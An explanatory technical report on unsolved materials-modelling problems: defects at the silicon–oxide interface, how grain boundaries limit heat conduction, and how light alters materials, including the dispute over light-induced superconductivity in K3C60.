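A layer of partly oxidised silicon about 0.5 nanometres thick lies between the silicon and its oxide. Silicon atoms in this layer have one, two or three oxygen neighbours. Much of the evidence comes from photoemission, in which X-rays knock electrons out of the atoms. Each oxygen neighbour pulls charge away from a silicon atom, which makes an inner electron harder to remove by roughly 1 electronvolt (eV). The measured energies therefore show how many silicon atoms have each number of neighbours. *Machine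 Learning Force Field for Thermal Oxidation of Silicon* (Cvitkovich, Fehringer and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence from electron microscope images and from measurements of the energy that an electron beam loses in the layer. Researchers have nevertheless proposed various structures for the interface, including an atomically sharp one.

Some silicon atoms at the interface bond to only three neighbours, which leaves each with an unpaired electron. This is called a dangling bond, and it can trap charge. Experimenters count dangling bonds with electron spin resonance. In a magnetic field, the spin of an unpaired electron absorbs microwaves of a particular frequency, and experimenters calculate the number of unpaired electrons from the strength of the absorption. Before further treatment, they typically find between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹² dangling bonds per square centimetre. A silicon (100)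 surface, the one most chips use, has about 6.8 × 10¹⁴ atoms per square centimetre, so the lower figure is about one dangling bond per 680 surface atoms.

Manufacturers then heat the wafer in hydrogen, which attaches to the dangling bonds and makes them harmless. This can leave about 10¹⁰ active defects per square centimetre, or one per 68,000 surface atoms. Some of the hydrogen breaks away over years of use, which is one reason transistors age.

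None of these techniques gives the position of every atom. They mostly average over very large numbers of atoms, and many different arrangements would produce the same averages.

### Many arrangements with similar energies

A program can usually find the right structure for a simple crystal from a reasonable guess, but at the interface different guesses lead to different answers. A silicon atom takes up about 2.2 times as much space in the oxide as in the crystal, so the two sides can't match bond for bond. Some bonds near the interface have to be stretched, bent or left unmade, and this can happen in a huge number of ways. A patch 3 nanometres square has about 60 silicon atoms in its surface layer. If each atom could bond in just two ways, independently of the others, the patch would have 2⁶⁰ arrangements, or about 10¹⁸.

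Small errors in energy can change which arrangement of atoms appears most stable. In *Modelling atomic and nanoscale structure in the silicon-oxygen system*, Erhard, Rohrer and colleagues (2023) calculated which crystalline form of silicon dioxide is stable at each temperature and pressure. Raising the energies of two forms by only 0.005 eV per atom brought the resulting phase diagram much closer to the accepted one.

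Theorists have often simplified the problem by replacing the glass with a crystal. *Validity of the bond-energy picture for the energetics at Si-SiO2 interfaces* describes two models that attach silicon to tridymite, a crystalline form of silicon dioxide. Even then, there are many ways to join the two. According to the American Physical Society, Ye-Fei Li and Zhi-Pan Liu of Fudan University considered 2,497 combinations of silicon and silicon dioxide lattices and found only 40 with the pattern they were looking for.

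Substituting tridymite for the glass also seems to distort the result. When Jeong and colleagues simulated further oxidation from both starting points, new oxygen spread fairly evenly across the interface under the glass, but gathered in one region under tridymite and made the interface much rougher. In experiments, by contrast, long oxidation brings both smooth and rough silicon to a roughness of only about 0.3 nanometres.

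### Growth takes too long to simulate

A real interface doesn't reach the arrangement with the lowest energy, so finding that arrangement wouldn't be enough. Dangling bonds raise the energy, but some remain because the atoms around them get stuck. How many remain depends on the temperature, the pressure and the time in the furnace. A method that predicts defects therefore has to simulate the growth of the oxide, or use a shortcut that gives the same result.

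The direct approach is molecular dynamics. A program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms for a very short time and repeats. Each step can cover only one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because atoms vibrate so quickly. Oxidation is far slower. Experiments with oxygen isotopes show that an oxygen molecule passes through the oxide intact and reacts when it reaches the silicon. On the way it has to squeeze through narrow gaps, with an energy barrier E of about 1.2 eV. The average wait before it gets through is roughly

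τ = (1 / ν) × exp(E / kT)

where ν is the number of attempts per second, about 10¹³, and kT is the thermal energy, 0.086 eV at 1,000 K. The wait comes to about 0.1 microseconds, so one jump takes more than 50 million steps of two femtoseconds.

Jeong and colleagues met this limit in their own simulation. Bare silicon grew about 0.5 nanometres of oxide in the first 20 nanoseconds, but almost nothing more reacted when they continued to about 70 nanoseconds. They estimated that adding another 80 oxygen atoms to their patch, about 2 nanometres wide, would take at least 75 milliseconds of simulated time, or 3.75 × 10¹³ steps. This would add about 0.4 nanometres of oxide. At 1,000 steps a second, a computer would need about 1,200 years. Extra processors allow a larger patch but barely shorten the run, since each step needs the result of the one before. Raising the temperature makes the jumps more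 frequent, but it can also change which reactions take place.

### Rare defects need large samples

At 10¹² defects per square centimetre, a patch of interface 10 nanometres square contains one defect on average. With 5 nanometres of silicon and oxide in depth, the patch has about 30,000 atoms. Random counts vary by about the square root of the number counted, so measuring the density to within 10% takes about 100 defects, or 3 million atoms. At 10¹⁰ defects per square centimetre, it takes 300 million atoms. Researchers can divide these atoms among many small simulations, but a very small patch can't reproduce the roughness of a real interface, and they still have to simulate the oxide's growth in each patch.

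DFT can't handle that many atoms because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms. A larger sample has more electron states, the program needs more numbers to describe each state, and it has to keep each state mathematically independent of all the others. Each of these three factors grows in proportion to the number of atoms. If a calculation with 100 atoms takes a minute, one with 10,000 takes a million times longer, or almost two years.

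The *200 Euro Prize Problem*, a challenge from the Technical University of Munich, puts the practical limit at a few hundred or a few thousand atoms. Specialised programs can go further. The Oden Institute at the University of Texas describes a calculation on about 100,000 silicon atoms that involved roughly 10¹³ numbers, whereas recording the atoms' positions would take only three numbers per atom. Such a calculation covers a single arrangement of atoms, and a growth simulation needs a new calculation at every step.

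### Learning the forces from DFT

Machine-learned interatomic potentials make each step much cheaper. Researchers use DFT to calculate the energies and forces in many small structures, then train a model to predict them from the atoms' positions alone. Most such models assume that the total energy is a sum of contributions from individual atoms, each of which depends only on its surroundings:

E = Σi ε(di)

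Here di is a set of numbers that describes the neighbours of atom i within a few ångströms. It doesn't change if the whole structure rotates. In the type of potential that Cvitkovich and colleagues used, the contribution ε comes from comparing these surroundings with examples in the training data:

ε(d) = Σs αs K(d, ds)

K measures how similar d is to example ds, and training sets the weights αs. The force on an atom follows from how E changes when the atom moves. Because each contribution depends only on nearby atoms, simulating 100 times as many atoms takes about 100 times as much computation, rather than a million times as much.

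Cvitkovich and colleagues trained their potential on more than 900 DFT calculations, then simulated bare silicon exposed to oxygen at 50 times atmospheric pressure. They needed the high pressure because ordinary oxidation takes seconds, which is too long to simulate. The potential's energies differed from DFT by less than 0.01 eV per atom on average across more than 400 test structures. They also compared it with ReaxFF, an older kind of model in which researchers choose the formulas and fit the constants.

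| | ReaxFF | Machine-learned potential | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon–oxygen bond length (ångströms) | 1.57 | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| Density near the interface (g/cm³) | 2.45 | 2.37 | 2.36–2.41 |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 2.65 | 2.5 | 2.24–2.36 |
| Thickness of the partly oxidised layer (nm) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The clearest improvement is in the thickness of the partly oxidised layer, because the new potential corrects ReaxFF's tendency to let oxygen spread too far into the silicon. The bond length is no closer to experiment than before, and the oxide is still too dense.

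Erhard and colleagues built a more general potential, for silicon, its oxide and mixtures of the two. Its training data had to include atomic surroundings that occur only in samples too large for DFT. So they ran large simulations with several potentials trained on the same data and looked for atoms for which the potentials gave different predictions. They cut out a small cube around each such atom, kept its immediate neighbours fixed, and melted and cooled the rest so that the edges of the cube joined smoothly. They could then run DFT on the cube. The final training set had 11,428 structures.

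Silicon monoxide was a good test because it is really a fine mixture of silicon and silicon dioxide, and therefore full of interfaces. The simulated silicon regions were 2.4 to 5.4 nanometres across, depending on the cooling rate, compared with 3 to 4 nanometres under electron microscopes. One older potential produced a uniform material instead. The new potential is about 100 times faster than the type Cvitkovich and colleagues used. Others have applied machine-learned potentials to different ways of making the oxide, as in *Atomic-Scale Mechanisms of SiO2 Plasma-Enhanced Chemical Vapor Deposition Revealed by Molecular Dynamics* (2026).

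### Where the potentials fail

The potentials do worst on defects, which matter most to a chip maker. Cvitkovich and colleagues' simulations produced 1.3 × 10¹⁴ dangling bonds per square centimetre, 26 times the measured 5 × 10¹². The simulated patches were 1.5 nanometres square and had 2.9 dangling bonds on average. At the measured density, only about one patch in nine would have any.

Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted every atom with a missing neighbour, while spin resonance detects only some of these, and because real samples contain hydrogen. The researchers also suspect that a few microseconds at high temperature would have repaired some of the bonds. They may be right, but their simulations lasted only nanoseconds, which is too short to test this.

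Erhard and colleagues' potential has a typical error of 0.002 to 0.005 eV per atom for glassy silicon dioxide, but 0.038 eV per atom for disordered material with less oxygen, such as the partly oxidised layer. It also gives 2.80 eV for the energy needed to remove an atom from crystalline silicon, whereas DFT gives 4.09 eV. Removing an atom breaks four bonds, so this error is directly relevant to defects. For a crystal at equilibrium at 1,000 K, an error of that size would make the predicted number of vacancies about three million times too high. Some other errors come from the DFT training data. Silicon dioxide melts at about 2,400 K in the simulation and 2,000 K in reality, which Erhard and colleagues attribute to the exchange-correlation functional.

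Charge adds another difficulty, because a defect can change shape when it traps an electron and most of these potentials don't model electrons. *Design Space of Self-Consistent Electrostatic Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes this problem for a missing oxygen atom in silicon dioxide. A general-purpose potential always kept the defect close to its uncharged shape, so the researchers had to force two silicon atoms apart to get training examples of the other shapes. *Machine learning Hamiltonian enables scalable and accurate defect calculations* (2026) instead applies machine learning to the Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that determines the electrons' energies. Both papers study missing oxygen inside the oxide, which is simpler than the interface.

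A faster potential also doesn't reduce the number of steps. Jeong and colleagues tried to avoid most of them with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Their program moves and turns an oxygen molecule, lets the surrounding atoms adjust and calculates the energy barrier for the move. It earns a reward if the molecule eventually splits and joins the solid, and a larger reward if the barriers along the way were low. Early on, it mostly pushed the molecule out into empty space, and it first succeeded after about 145 attempts. Later, it succeeded in more than half of its attempts.

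The average barrier fell from 1.50 to 1.21 eV during training, close to the measured 1.2 eV. The program was rewarded for low barriers, and the researchers tightened the target after every round, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. With more training, the barrier might have fallen below the measured value.

The trained program added 80 oxygen atoms and kept the interface about as flat as before, but its structures had between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ dangling bonds per square centimetre. The forces came from ReaxFF, the model that made the partly oxidised layer twice as thick as it should be. Jeong and colleagues expect their method to work with a machine-learned potential as well. Combining the two would be an obvious next attempt at the prize problem, though the simulation would still need to include hydrogen and charged defects before a chip maker could rely on its defect counts.

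## Can heat flow be predicted from a material's grain structure?

One prize is for a method that links grain structure to thermal properties. Schock doesn't specify a material or a required accuracy. A method that worked only for silicon would be a much smaller achievement than one that worked for any ceramic.

Predicting heat flow in a perfect crystal is close to a solved problem. *Phonon-Mediated Thermal Transport in Nanocrystalline Silicon Using Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Rezgui, Coll Benejam and colleagues, 2026) calculated the thermal conductivity (κ) of crystalline silicon and came close to the measured values over a range of temperatures. Grain boundaries make the calculation much harder, because their resistance to heat flow depends on atomic details that researchers rarely know.

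### What limits a phonon's path

The formula κ ≈ ⅓ C v ℓ gives a rough estimate of how far phonons travel. In diamond at room temperature, the heat capacity C is about 1.8 million joules per cubic metre per kelvin and the phonon speed v is about 13,000 metres per second. A single crystal has a thermal conductivity κ of about 2,200 watts per metre per kelvin, so the average path length ℓ is about 280 nanometres.

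Several things cut the path short. Phonons scatter off each other, because one vibration slightly changes the stiffness of the bonds that another has to pass through. This happens more often in a hot crystal, which contains more phonons. Impurities, missing atoms and grain boundaries scatter them too. If these processes are independent, their rates add up:

1/ℓ = 1/ℓ_phonon + 1/ℓ_defect + 1/ℓ_boundary

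The shortest of the three distances matters most. *Simultaneous Evaluation of Heat Capacity and In-plane Thermal Conductivity* (2020) found that a diamond membrane one micrometre thick had a heat capacity close to that of natural diamond but conducted heat along its plane about 20 times worse. The grains had therefore left C almost unchanged. The membrane's κ also showed no obvious change with temperature, as expected if boundaries and defects stop phonons before they hit each other.

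### The simplest model

When a heat flux q crosses a grain of width d, the temperature falls by qd/κ_bulk inside the grain, where κ_bulk is the conductivity of a single crystal. At the boundary it drops abruptly by a further qR, where R is the thermal resistance of the boundary. Adding the two and dividing by qd gives the conductivity of the whole material, κ_eff:

1/κ_eff = 1/κ_bulk + R/d

*A new model for the effective thermal conductivity of polycrystalline solids* (Badry and Ahmed, 2020) traces the formula to two earlier papers. Nan and Birringer's 1998 version had 2R instead of R. Yang and colleagues corrected this to R in 2002, because two neighbouring grains share each boundary.

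For diamond with κ_bulk = 2,200, R = 10⁻⁹ m²K/W and grains of 100 nanometres, 1/κ_eff = 0.00045 + 0.01, so κ_eff is about 96, less than a twentieth of the bulk value. The grain boundaries contribute almost all the resistance, so doubling κ_bulk would raise κ_eff only to about 98.

That value of R is optimistic. Published estimates for diamond run from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ m²K/W, according to Sood, Cheaito and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Visualization of Thermal Conductivity Suppression Due to Enhanced Phonon Scattering*. The formula gives these conductivities at the two ends of the range:

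| Grain size | κ_eff if R = 10⁻⁹ | κ_eff if R = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 10 | 1 |
| 100 nm | 96 | 10 |
| 1 µm | 690 | 96 |
| 10 µm | 1,800 | 690 |

Diamond with 100-nanometre grains could easily pass the threshold of 20 in Discovered Materials' benchmark or miss it by half, depending on a property of the grain boundaries that nobody can determine from an image of the grains.

No single R fits the measurements either. The review *Thermal Properties of Graphene, Carbon Nanotubes and Nanostructured Carbon Materials* (2011) gives a κ of about 550 for diamond with grains of 3 to 4 micrometres, which implies an R of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Diamond with grains of 3 to 5 nanometres has reached a κ of about 12, which implies an R of about 0.3 × 10⁻⁹. Differences in purity might explain part of this gap, and the formula is also least reliable when grains are a few nanometres wide.

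### What the model leaves out

The formula uses one average path length, ℓ, for all phonons, but some travel much farther than others. Suppose that phonons that travel 0.1 micrometres between collisions carry half the heat in a crystal, and phonons that travel 10 micrometres carry the other half at the same speed. The long-path phonons must store far less heat, so the average ℓ is only about 0.2 micrometres. Adding boundaries that on their own would limit every path to 1 micrometre cuts κ by half, because they block nearly all the heat that the long-path phonons carried. A calculation with the average ℓ predicts a drop of only 17%.

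Whether a phonon crosses a grain boundary also depends on its frequency. In silicon, most phonons below about 2 to 3 terahertz pass through, but few much above 4 terahertz do.

A boundary can affect the crystal well beyond its own few atomic layers. Sood and colleagues mapped κ across boron-doped diamond with grains about 23 micrometres wide. A laser pulse heated a thin aluminium coating, and a second pulse tracked its cooling through the change in how much light it reflected. κ was about 1,000 in the middle of large grains and about 400 at the boundaries, and the reduction extended about 10 micrometres into the grain. The laser spot was about 4 micrometres wide, which blurs the map, so the researchers simulated the measurement as well. They concluded that the usual picture of a boundary as a separate resistance is incomplete. In one of their models, the conductivity at a distance x from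 a boundary that scatters phonons in random directions is

κ(x) = κ_bulk × x / (x + ℓ)

They estimate that ℓ is 1 micrometre for the phonons that carry most of diamond's heat. With that value, κ is half its bulk value 1 micrometre from the boundary and 91% of it at 10 micrometres. In a 100-nanometre grain, no point is farther than 50 nanometres from a boundary, so κ is at most about 5% of the bulk value. The simple formula still uses the bulk value of 2,200 for the inside of such a grain.

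The thermal resistance of a grain boundary, R, depends on the relative orientation of the crystals on either side. *Thermal resistance of grain boundaries in silicon nanowires by nonequilibrium molecular dynamics* (Bohrer, Schröer et al., 2017) simulated silicon crystals twisted against each other. R rose with the twist angle up to 40° and then stayed near 1.56 × 10⁻⁹ m²K/W, except for a 30% drop near 90°, where the two crystals line up again.

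Real boundaries are less orderly. *Heat Transport at Silicon Grain Boundaries* (Isotta, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports measured R values from about zero to 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ for individual boundaries. Low-energy boundaries usually had a low R, with several exceptions, and roughness or tiny mirror-image layers of crystal could change R considerably. In silicon made by pressing and heating powder, boundaries between strongly misaligned grains had an R of 5 to 30 × 10⁻⁹. For 100-nanometre grains, the simple formula gives a κ of 34 with R = 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 with R = 30 × 10⁻⁹. Measurements on silicon with grains of about this size give a κ of roughly 10, compared with 148 for a single crystal.

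Theory does better when the geometry is simple. A Materials Research Society conference abstract (MRS, 2025) reports that resistances extracted from conductivity maps agree well with calculated ones when heat crosses the boundary at a right angle.

Chemistry matters because impurities collect at boundaries. In boron-doped diamond, much of the boron sits within 1 to 20 nanometres of one. Badry and Ahmed therefore treat the boundary as a thin layer with its own thickness l and conductivity κ_gb, so that R = l/κ_gb and

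κ_eff = (d + l) / (d/κ_bulk + R)

They calculated R for a layer 2.5 nanometres thick in a material with a κ of 1. If the layer's κ is 0.1 throughout, R is 25 × 10⁻⁹. If κ falls steadily to 0.1 at the layer's centre and then rises back to 1, R is 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. The arrangement of impurities within a few nanometres can therefore change R about fourfold.

Researchers often have to fit the layer's thickness to data. *Critical role of phase-dependent properties in modeling photothermal sintering of LiCoO2 cathodes* (2026) obtained a layer thickness of 1.8 nanometres for a battery material from films whose grain size and κ were already known. This value is useful for similar films but doesn't give R for a new material.

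### Grains in thin films

Grain shape makes κ depend on direction. *Fluctuation-based evaluation of thermal conductivity using deviational phonon Monte Carlo simulations* (2026) simulated 8,000 grains, about 100 nanometres across on average, in a cube 2 micrometres wide. Stretching the grains made κ differ between axes, but κ didn't depend only on grain length along the heat flow, because phonons also hit the grains' side walls.

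Diamond films have this kind of texture, and it varies with depth. They usually start from many tiny seeds, and some crystals outgrow their neighbours, which leaves fine grains at the bottom and wider columns above. Heat travelling up a column meets fewer boundaries than heat travelling sideways. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *High Thermal Conductivity of Back-End-of-Line Compatible Diamond Films*, collected measurements from many laboratories, including these on films of similar thickness:

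| Thickness | Growth temperature | κ along the film | κ through the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µm, from the top | 750 °C | 77 | 210 |
| 1 µm, from the bottom | 750 °C | 46 | 89 |
| 1 µm | 750 °C | 103 | 175 |
| 0.98 µm | 825 °C | 218 | not given |
| 0.8 µm | 400 °C | not given | about 300 |

The first two rows come from the same study. The laser method is most sensitive to the material nearest the heated surface, so the result depends on which side faces the laser.

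Liu and colleagues also grew their own films below 400 °C, cool enough not to damage a finished chip. They measured a κ of about 73 for a film 0.76 micrometres thick and 86 for one 1 micrometre thick. Both values are well above the company's threshold of 20, though the films grew on plain silicon, not a working chip. The top surface was too rough for the laser, so the researchers peeled the films off with sticky tape and measured the underside, where the grains are usually smallest. They couldn't measure κ separately in the two directions and assumed it was the same in both.

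Some of the disagreement between laboratories probably comes from the measurements. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the contact between the aluminium coating and the diamond had a resistance of 13 to 19 × 10⁻⁹ m²K/W. Their thinner film had a resistance of about 10 × 10⁻⁹, which was large enough to detect. Another group reported a κ of 300 for a film 130 nanometres thick. Such a film would have a resistance of only 0.4 × 10⁻⁹, so a small error in the contact resistance could hide it. Measurement errors like this could make an accurate prediction look wrong when it is judged for the prize.

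### Simulating boundaries and grains

Researchers use different methods for different scales. The Boltzmann transport equation follows how many phonons of each kind are present, how they move and how often they scatter. For a material that is uniform on average, it replaces the single ℓ with a sum:

κ = (1/3V) Σ C v² τ

V is the volume, C is now the heat capacity of one kind of phonon, v is its speed and τ is the average time between its collisions. *Ultimate confinement of phonon propagation in silicon nano-crystalline structure* (2018) used this sum for silicon with grains as small as 3 nanometres. The time between collisions with grain boundaries depended on the grain size and the fraction of phonons that crossed the boundaries. That fraction came from a formula with an adjustable constant. Earlier simulations had shown that this treatment stays accurate when grain sizes vary by about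 a third, so this variation may be less of a problem than the boundaries.

*Quantitatively Predicting Modal Thermal Conductivity of Nanocrystalline Si* (2021) calculated transmission separately for each of about 256,000 kinds of phonon. But the simulated grains were identical cubes, and a layer of disordered silicon represented every boundary.

Molecular dynamics can supply the missing R by simulating the motion of individual atoms. Rezgui and colleagues simulated a silicon bar 12 nanometres long with a boundary in the middle. They kept one end at 400 K and the other at 300 K, then calculated R by dividing the temperature drop at the boundary by the heat flux. When they made the boundary rougher by displacing the nearby atoms in a wave, R rose from 0.50 to 1.66 × 10⁻⁹ m²K/W as the height of the wave rose from 1 to 3 ångströms. Two older potentials gave 1.08 and 1.17 × 10⁻⁹ m²K/W for the roughest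 boundary. All these values lie within the measured range, so experiments don't yet show which potential is best. The accuracy of the researchers' own potential at a rough boundary is uncertain because they trained it on bulk silicon. The bar was also far shorter than the paths of many phonons in silicon. It contained 5,350 atoms, whereas a silicon grain 100 nanometres across contains about 50 million.

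At larger scales, phase-field models represent each grain by a smooth variable that is 1 inside the grain and 0 outside, and calculate how the boundaries move as the grains grow. Badry and Ahmed used such a model to map the grains, gave the grains and boundaries different conductivities, and solved the ordinary heat equation for the whole sample. Their simulations agreed with their formula, but both rely on heat diffusing normally within each grain. This condition fails when the grain is smaller than the phonons' paths, as in fine-grained diamond.

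A machine-learned surrogate could combine these scales with little computation. Researchers would run the slow simulations on many grain structures and train a model to predict κ from an image or a list of grains. Any errors in R would carry over to the model's predictions, which could also be badly wrong for kinds of boundary missing from the training data.

### From a wanted κ to a material

Designing a better heat conductor means working back from a target conductivity to a grain structure, and many structures give the same conductivity. In the simple model, diamond has a κ of 96 with 100-nanometre grains and clean boundaries, or with grains ten times larger and boundaries ten times more resistive. To raise Liu and colleagues' κ of 86 to 300, the ratio of grain size to boundary resistance, d/R, would have to increase about fourfold, but the formula doesn't determine whether to enlarge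 the grains or improve the boundaries.

A real structure has far more variables than d and R. Five numbers describe the geometry of one flat boundary, three for the rotation between the crystals and two for the direction of the boundary plane. Ten values for each number would give 100,000 combinations. Crystal symmetry makes many of these equivalent, but a film contains a mixture of boundaries, and their roughness and chemistry also affect heat flow.

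Most of the structures a computer could generate would also be impossible to grow. A manufacturer can't place grains one by one, and can only choose things like the seeds, gas mixture, temperature and time. Each choice affects several properties. Growing diamond at a lower temperature protects the chip but tends to leave more defects and non-diamond carbon, which scatter phonons. A thicker film allows wider grains near the top, but a chip may have no room for it. A design method therefore needs models of both growth and heat flow.

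Grain growth is itself an open research problem. Columbia University's *Barmak and Colleagues Win the Prestigious NSF DMREF Award* describes a four-year, $1.8 million project on "microstructure by design" that combines growth experiments, data analysis, simulation and theory. Experimenters have improved diamond films by adjusting the growth process. The group that reported a κ of about 300 at 400 °C added oxygen to the gas and grew the film in stages, which helped the grains spread sideways early on.

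## How does light change the behaviour of a material?

One prize is for explaining why light changes the behaviour of materials. Schock gives no further detail, and the exact wording of the problem does not seem to be public. The company could want a general theory of how materials respond to light, an explanation of the unusual states that intense laser pulses produce, or a way to predict what a given pulse will do to a given material. A general theory would be an odd choice, because physicists can already calculate fairly well how most solids absorb and reflect ordinary light. The effects of intense pulses are much less settled.

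### Pushing atoms with light

A visible photon carries 1.6 to 3.1 eV, enough to lift an electron across the energy gap of many semiconductors. Electrons hold the atoms together, so moving some of them into other states changes the forces. In the simplest picture, an atom sits on a spring of stiffness K and the excited electrons add a constant force F. Its energy at a displacement u is then

E(u) = ½ K u² − F u

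The minimum moves from u = 0 to u = F/K. If the pulse is much shorter than a vibration, the atom starts at u = 0 and oscillates around the new minimum, swinging out as far as 2F/K. Excitation can also weaken the spring. When a pulse excites roughly a tenth of silicon's bonding electrons, the crystal becomes disordered in less than a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), before the atoms have time to heat up.

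Infrared photons of about 0.01 to 0.2 eV can drive vibrations directly. Where the atoms carry charge, the light's field pulls positive and negative ions in opposite directions, and a pulse tuned to one vibration makes it swing strongly. The swing averages to zero, so it would leave the average structure unchanged if vibrations were independent. But they affect each other. If Q is the displacement of the driven vibration and R that of another, the energy can contain a coupling term:

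E = ½ a Q² + ½ b R² − g Q² R

Q² is positive whichever way the ions move, so the driven vibration always pushes R in the same direction. If the vibration has amplitude A, Q² averages A²/2 and R settles around gA²/2b. Doubling the amplitude therefore quadruples the change in structure. Physicists call this effect nonlinear phononics. *Probing quantum nonlinear phononics in multilayer graphene with time-resolved Raman scattering* (2026) studies it in a material as simple as stacked sheets of carbon.

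### Floquet states

Light can also change the states available to electrons without exciting them. Its field repeats with a period T = 2π/ω, and by a theorem of the mathematician Gaston Floquet, an electron in a repeating field has states of the form

ψ(t) = exp(−iεt/ħ) φ(t), where φ(t + T) = φ(t)

Since φ repeats, it contains only frequencies that are multiples of ω. The electron therefore appears at the energies ε, ε ± ħω, ε ± 2ħω and so on, and each of the material's energy bands gains copies spaced one photon energy apart. Where a copy crosses another band, the two can mix and open a gap.

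In graphene, a single sheet of carbon atoms, two bands touch at certain points. Circularly polarised light should separate them by about

gap ≈ 2 (e v E)² / (ħ ω³)

where v is the speed of the electrons, about a million metres per second, and E is the strength of the field. With photons of 0.2 eV and a field of 10 million volts per metre, the gap is about 0.011 eV. Light with that field is more than 100 million times as intense as sunlight. Experimenters therefore use short pulses, and the gap lasts only as long as the pulse.

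| Effect of the light | Typical photon energy | Time to appear | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited electrons change the forces on atoms | 1–3 eV | 0.1–1 picosecond | picoseconds to nanoseconds |
| A driven vibration shifts the structure | 0.01–0.2 eV | 0.1–1 picosecond | usually a few picoseconds |
| The field creates Floquet states | 0.1–1 eV | tens of femtoseconds | the length of the pulse |

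Physicists look for Floquet states with photoemission. One pulse drives the material, and a second, ultraviolet pulse knocks out electrons whose energies and directions reveal the bands. In 2013, a group at MIT drove the surface of bismuth selenide with photons of about 0.12 eV. They saw copies of the bands, with gaps where the copies crossed. Circularly polarised light opened an additional gap where the original bands touch.

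Floquet states were harder to demonstrate in graphene, because its electrons lose their coherence within a few tens of femtoseconds and a single cycle of 0.2 eV light takes 21. An earlier experiment had suggested that the states might not form there at all. Copies of the bands don't prove that they do, because the driving light also shakes electrons that have already left the surface, which produces copies at the same energies. In 2025, a team led from Göttingen distinguished the two effects by their interference, which makes some parts of each copy brighter than others. The pattern they measured could not be explained without Floquet states inside the graphene. The MIT group also reported Floquet states in graphene that year. The small gap at the points where the bands touch, which would change how graphene conducts, is harder to detect than the copies.

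### Signs of superconductivity in K₃C₆₀

The most disputed effect of light is superconductivity far above the normal Tc. K₃C₆₀, a crystal of ball-shaped molecules of 60 carbon atoms each with potassium between them, ordinarily superconducts below 20 K. The dispute began with *An optically stimulated superconducting-like phase in K3C60 far above equilibrium Tc* (2015), in which physicists hit the material with a mid-infrared pulse of 1.1 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). One picosecond later, they measured how it reflected terahertz light, which has a lower frequency than infrared. At 25 K and 100 K, the results fitted a superconductor with a gap of 0.011 eV. At 200 K, they were equally consistent with a superconductor close to its Tc and an ordinary metal whose electrons collide less often than usual.

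Those two descriptions are hard to tell apart because of what terahertz light measures. A material's conductivity has one part, σ₁, for current that loses energy and another, σ₂, for current that swings back and forth without losing any. In a superconductor far below Tc, σ₁ nearly vanishes at frequencies below the gap and σ₂ rises as 1/ω towards low frequency. In an ordinary metal whose electrons collide at a rate γ,

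σ₁ = D γ / (γ² + ω²) and σ₂ = D ω / (γ² + ω²)

where D depends on the number of mobile electrons and their mass. If γ is much smaller than ω, σ₁ is small and σ₂ is very nearly D/ω. A metal with few collisions therefore looks much like a superconductor unless the measurement reaches frequencies below γ.

### Could saturation produce the signal?

Dodge, Lopez and Sahota (2022), in *Optical Saturation Produces Spurious Evidence for Photoinduced Superconductivity in K3C60*, argued that an error in the analysis had made a better metal look like a superconductor. The infrared pulse mostly affects the top 220 nanometres of the sample, but the terahertz light used to measure the effect goes more than three times as deep. The measured reflection therefore mixes excited and unexcited material, and experimenters have to calculate the response of the surface alone. At 3 mJ/cm², this correction raised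 the maximum increase in reflectance from 3.4% in the raw data to 15%.

The original analysis assumed that the effect of the pulse fades exponentially with depth. That works if twice the energy always produces twice the effect. At these intensities it is doubtful: at 1 mJ/cm², the surface absorbs very roughly one infrared photon per C₆₀ molecule. In Dodge and colleagues' model, the change in conductivity at a depth z levels off instead:

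Δσ(z) = Δσ_max × f e^(−z/Λ) / (1 + f e^(−z/Λ))

Here Λ is the 220 nanometres and f is the energy of the pulse divided by the energy at which saturation sets in. Once the surface saturates, extra energy mainly affects deeper layers, so the excited region gets thicker. An analysis that keeps the thickness fixed attributes the stronger reflection to the surface and exaggerates the change there by a factor of about

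(1 + f) ln(1 + f) / f

Dodge and colleagues fitted the published data and found that saturation sets in at about 1 mJ/cm². A pulse of 3 mJ/cm² then has f = 3, so the exaggeration is 4 × 1.39 / 3, or 1.85.

After this correction, the electrons still collide, but less often than without the pulse. Their collision rate, expressed as an energy ħγ, falls from 3.6 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) without the pulse to 1.2 meV at 3 mJ/cm² and 0.6 meV at 4.5 mJ/cm². The correction also removes the negative σ₁ that the original analysis gave for the stronger pulse. The experimenters had interpreted this negative value as a light-induced superconductor amplifying the terahertz light.

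The experimenters, led by Andrea Cavalleri at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg, rejected the argument. Buzzi, Nicoletti and colleagues (2023) analysed the data with three models: exponential fading, saturation, and an effect proportional to the square root of the pulse energy. In all three, σ₂ rose as 1/ω, which they call the true fingerprint of superconductivity. Only the fall in σ₁ depended on the model. They attributed the remaining σ₁ to unpaired electrons, which any superconductor above absolute zero contains.

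The 1/ω rise is weaker evidence for superconductivity than they suggest. Even with Dodge and colleagues' scattering rate, ħγ, of 1.2 meV, an ordinary metal's σ₂ at 6.5 meV is within 4% of the D/ω expected for a superconductor. To tell the two apart, experimenters would have to measure well below 1.2 meV (about 0.3 terahertz), where a metal's σ₂ falls towards zero as the frequency decreases, while a superconductor's keeps rising.

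Thin films avoid much of the depth problem because the pulse reaches all the way through them. Dodge, Lopez and Sahota (2023), in *Status of the Spurious Evidence for Photoinduced Superconductivity*, used the Hamburg group's thin-film data to check their model. The films saturated at 1.08 ± 0.15 mJ/cm², which agrees well with the earlier estimate of 1.0 ± 0.5. This makes saturation very likely but doesn't rule out superconductivity, since a light-induced superconductor could saturate too.

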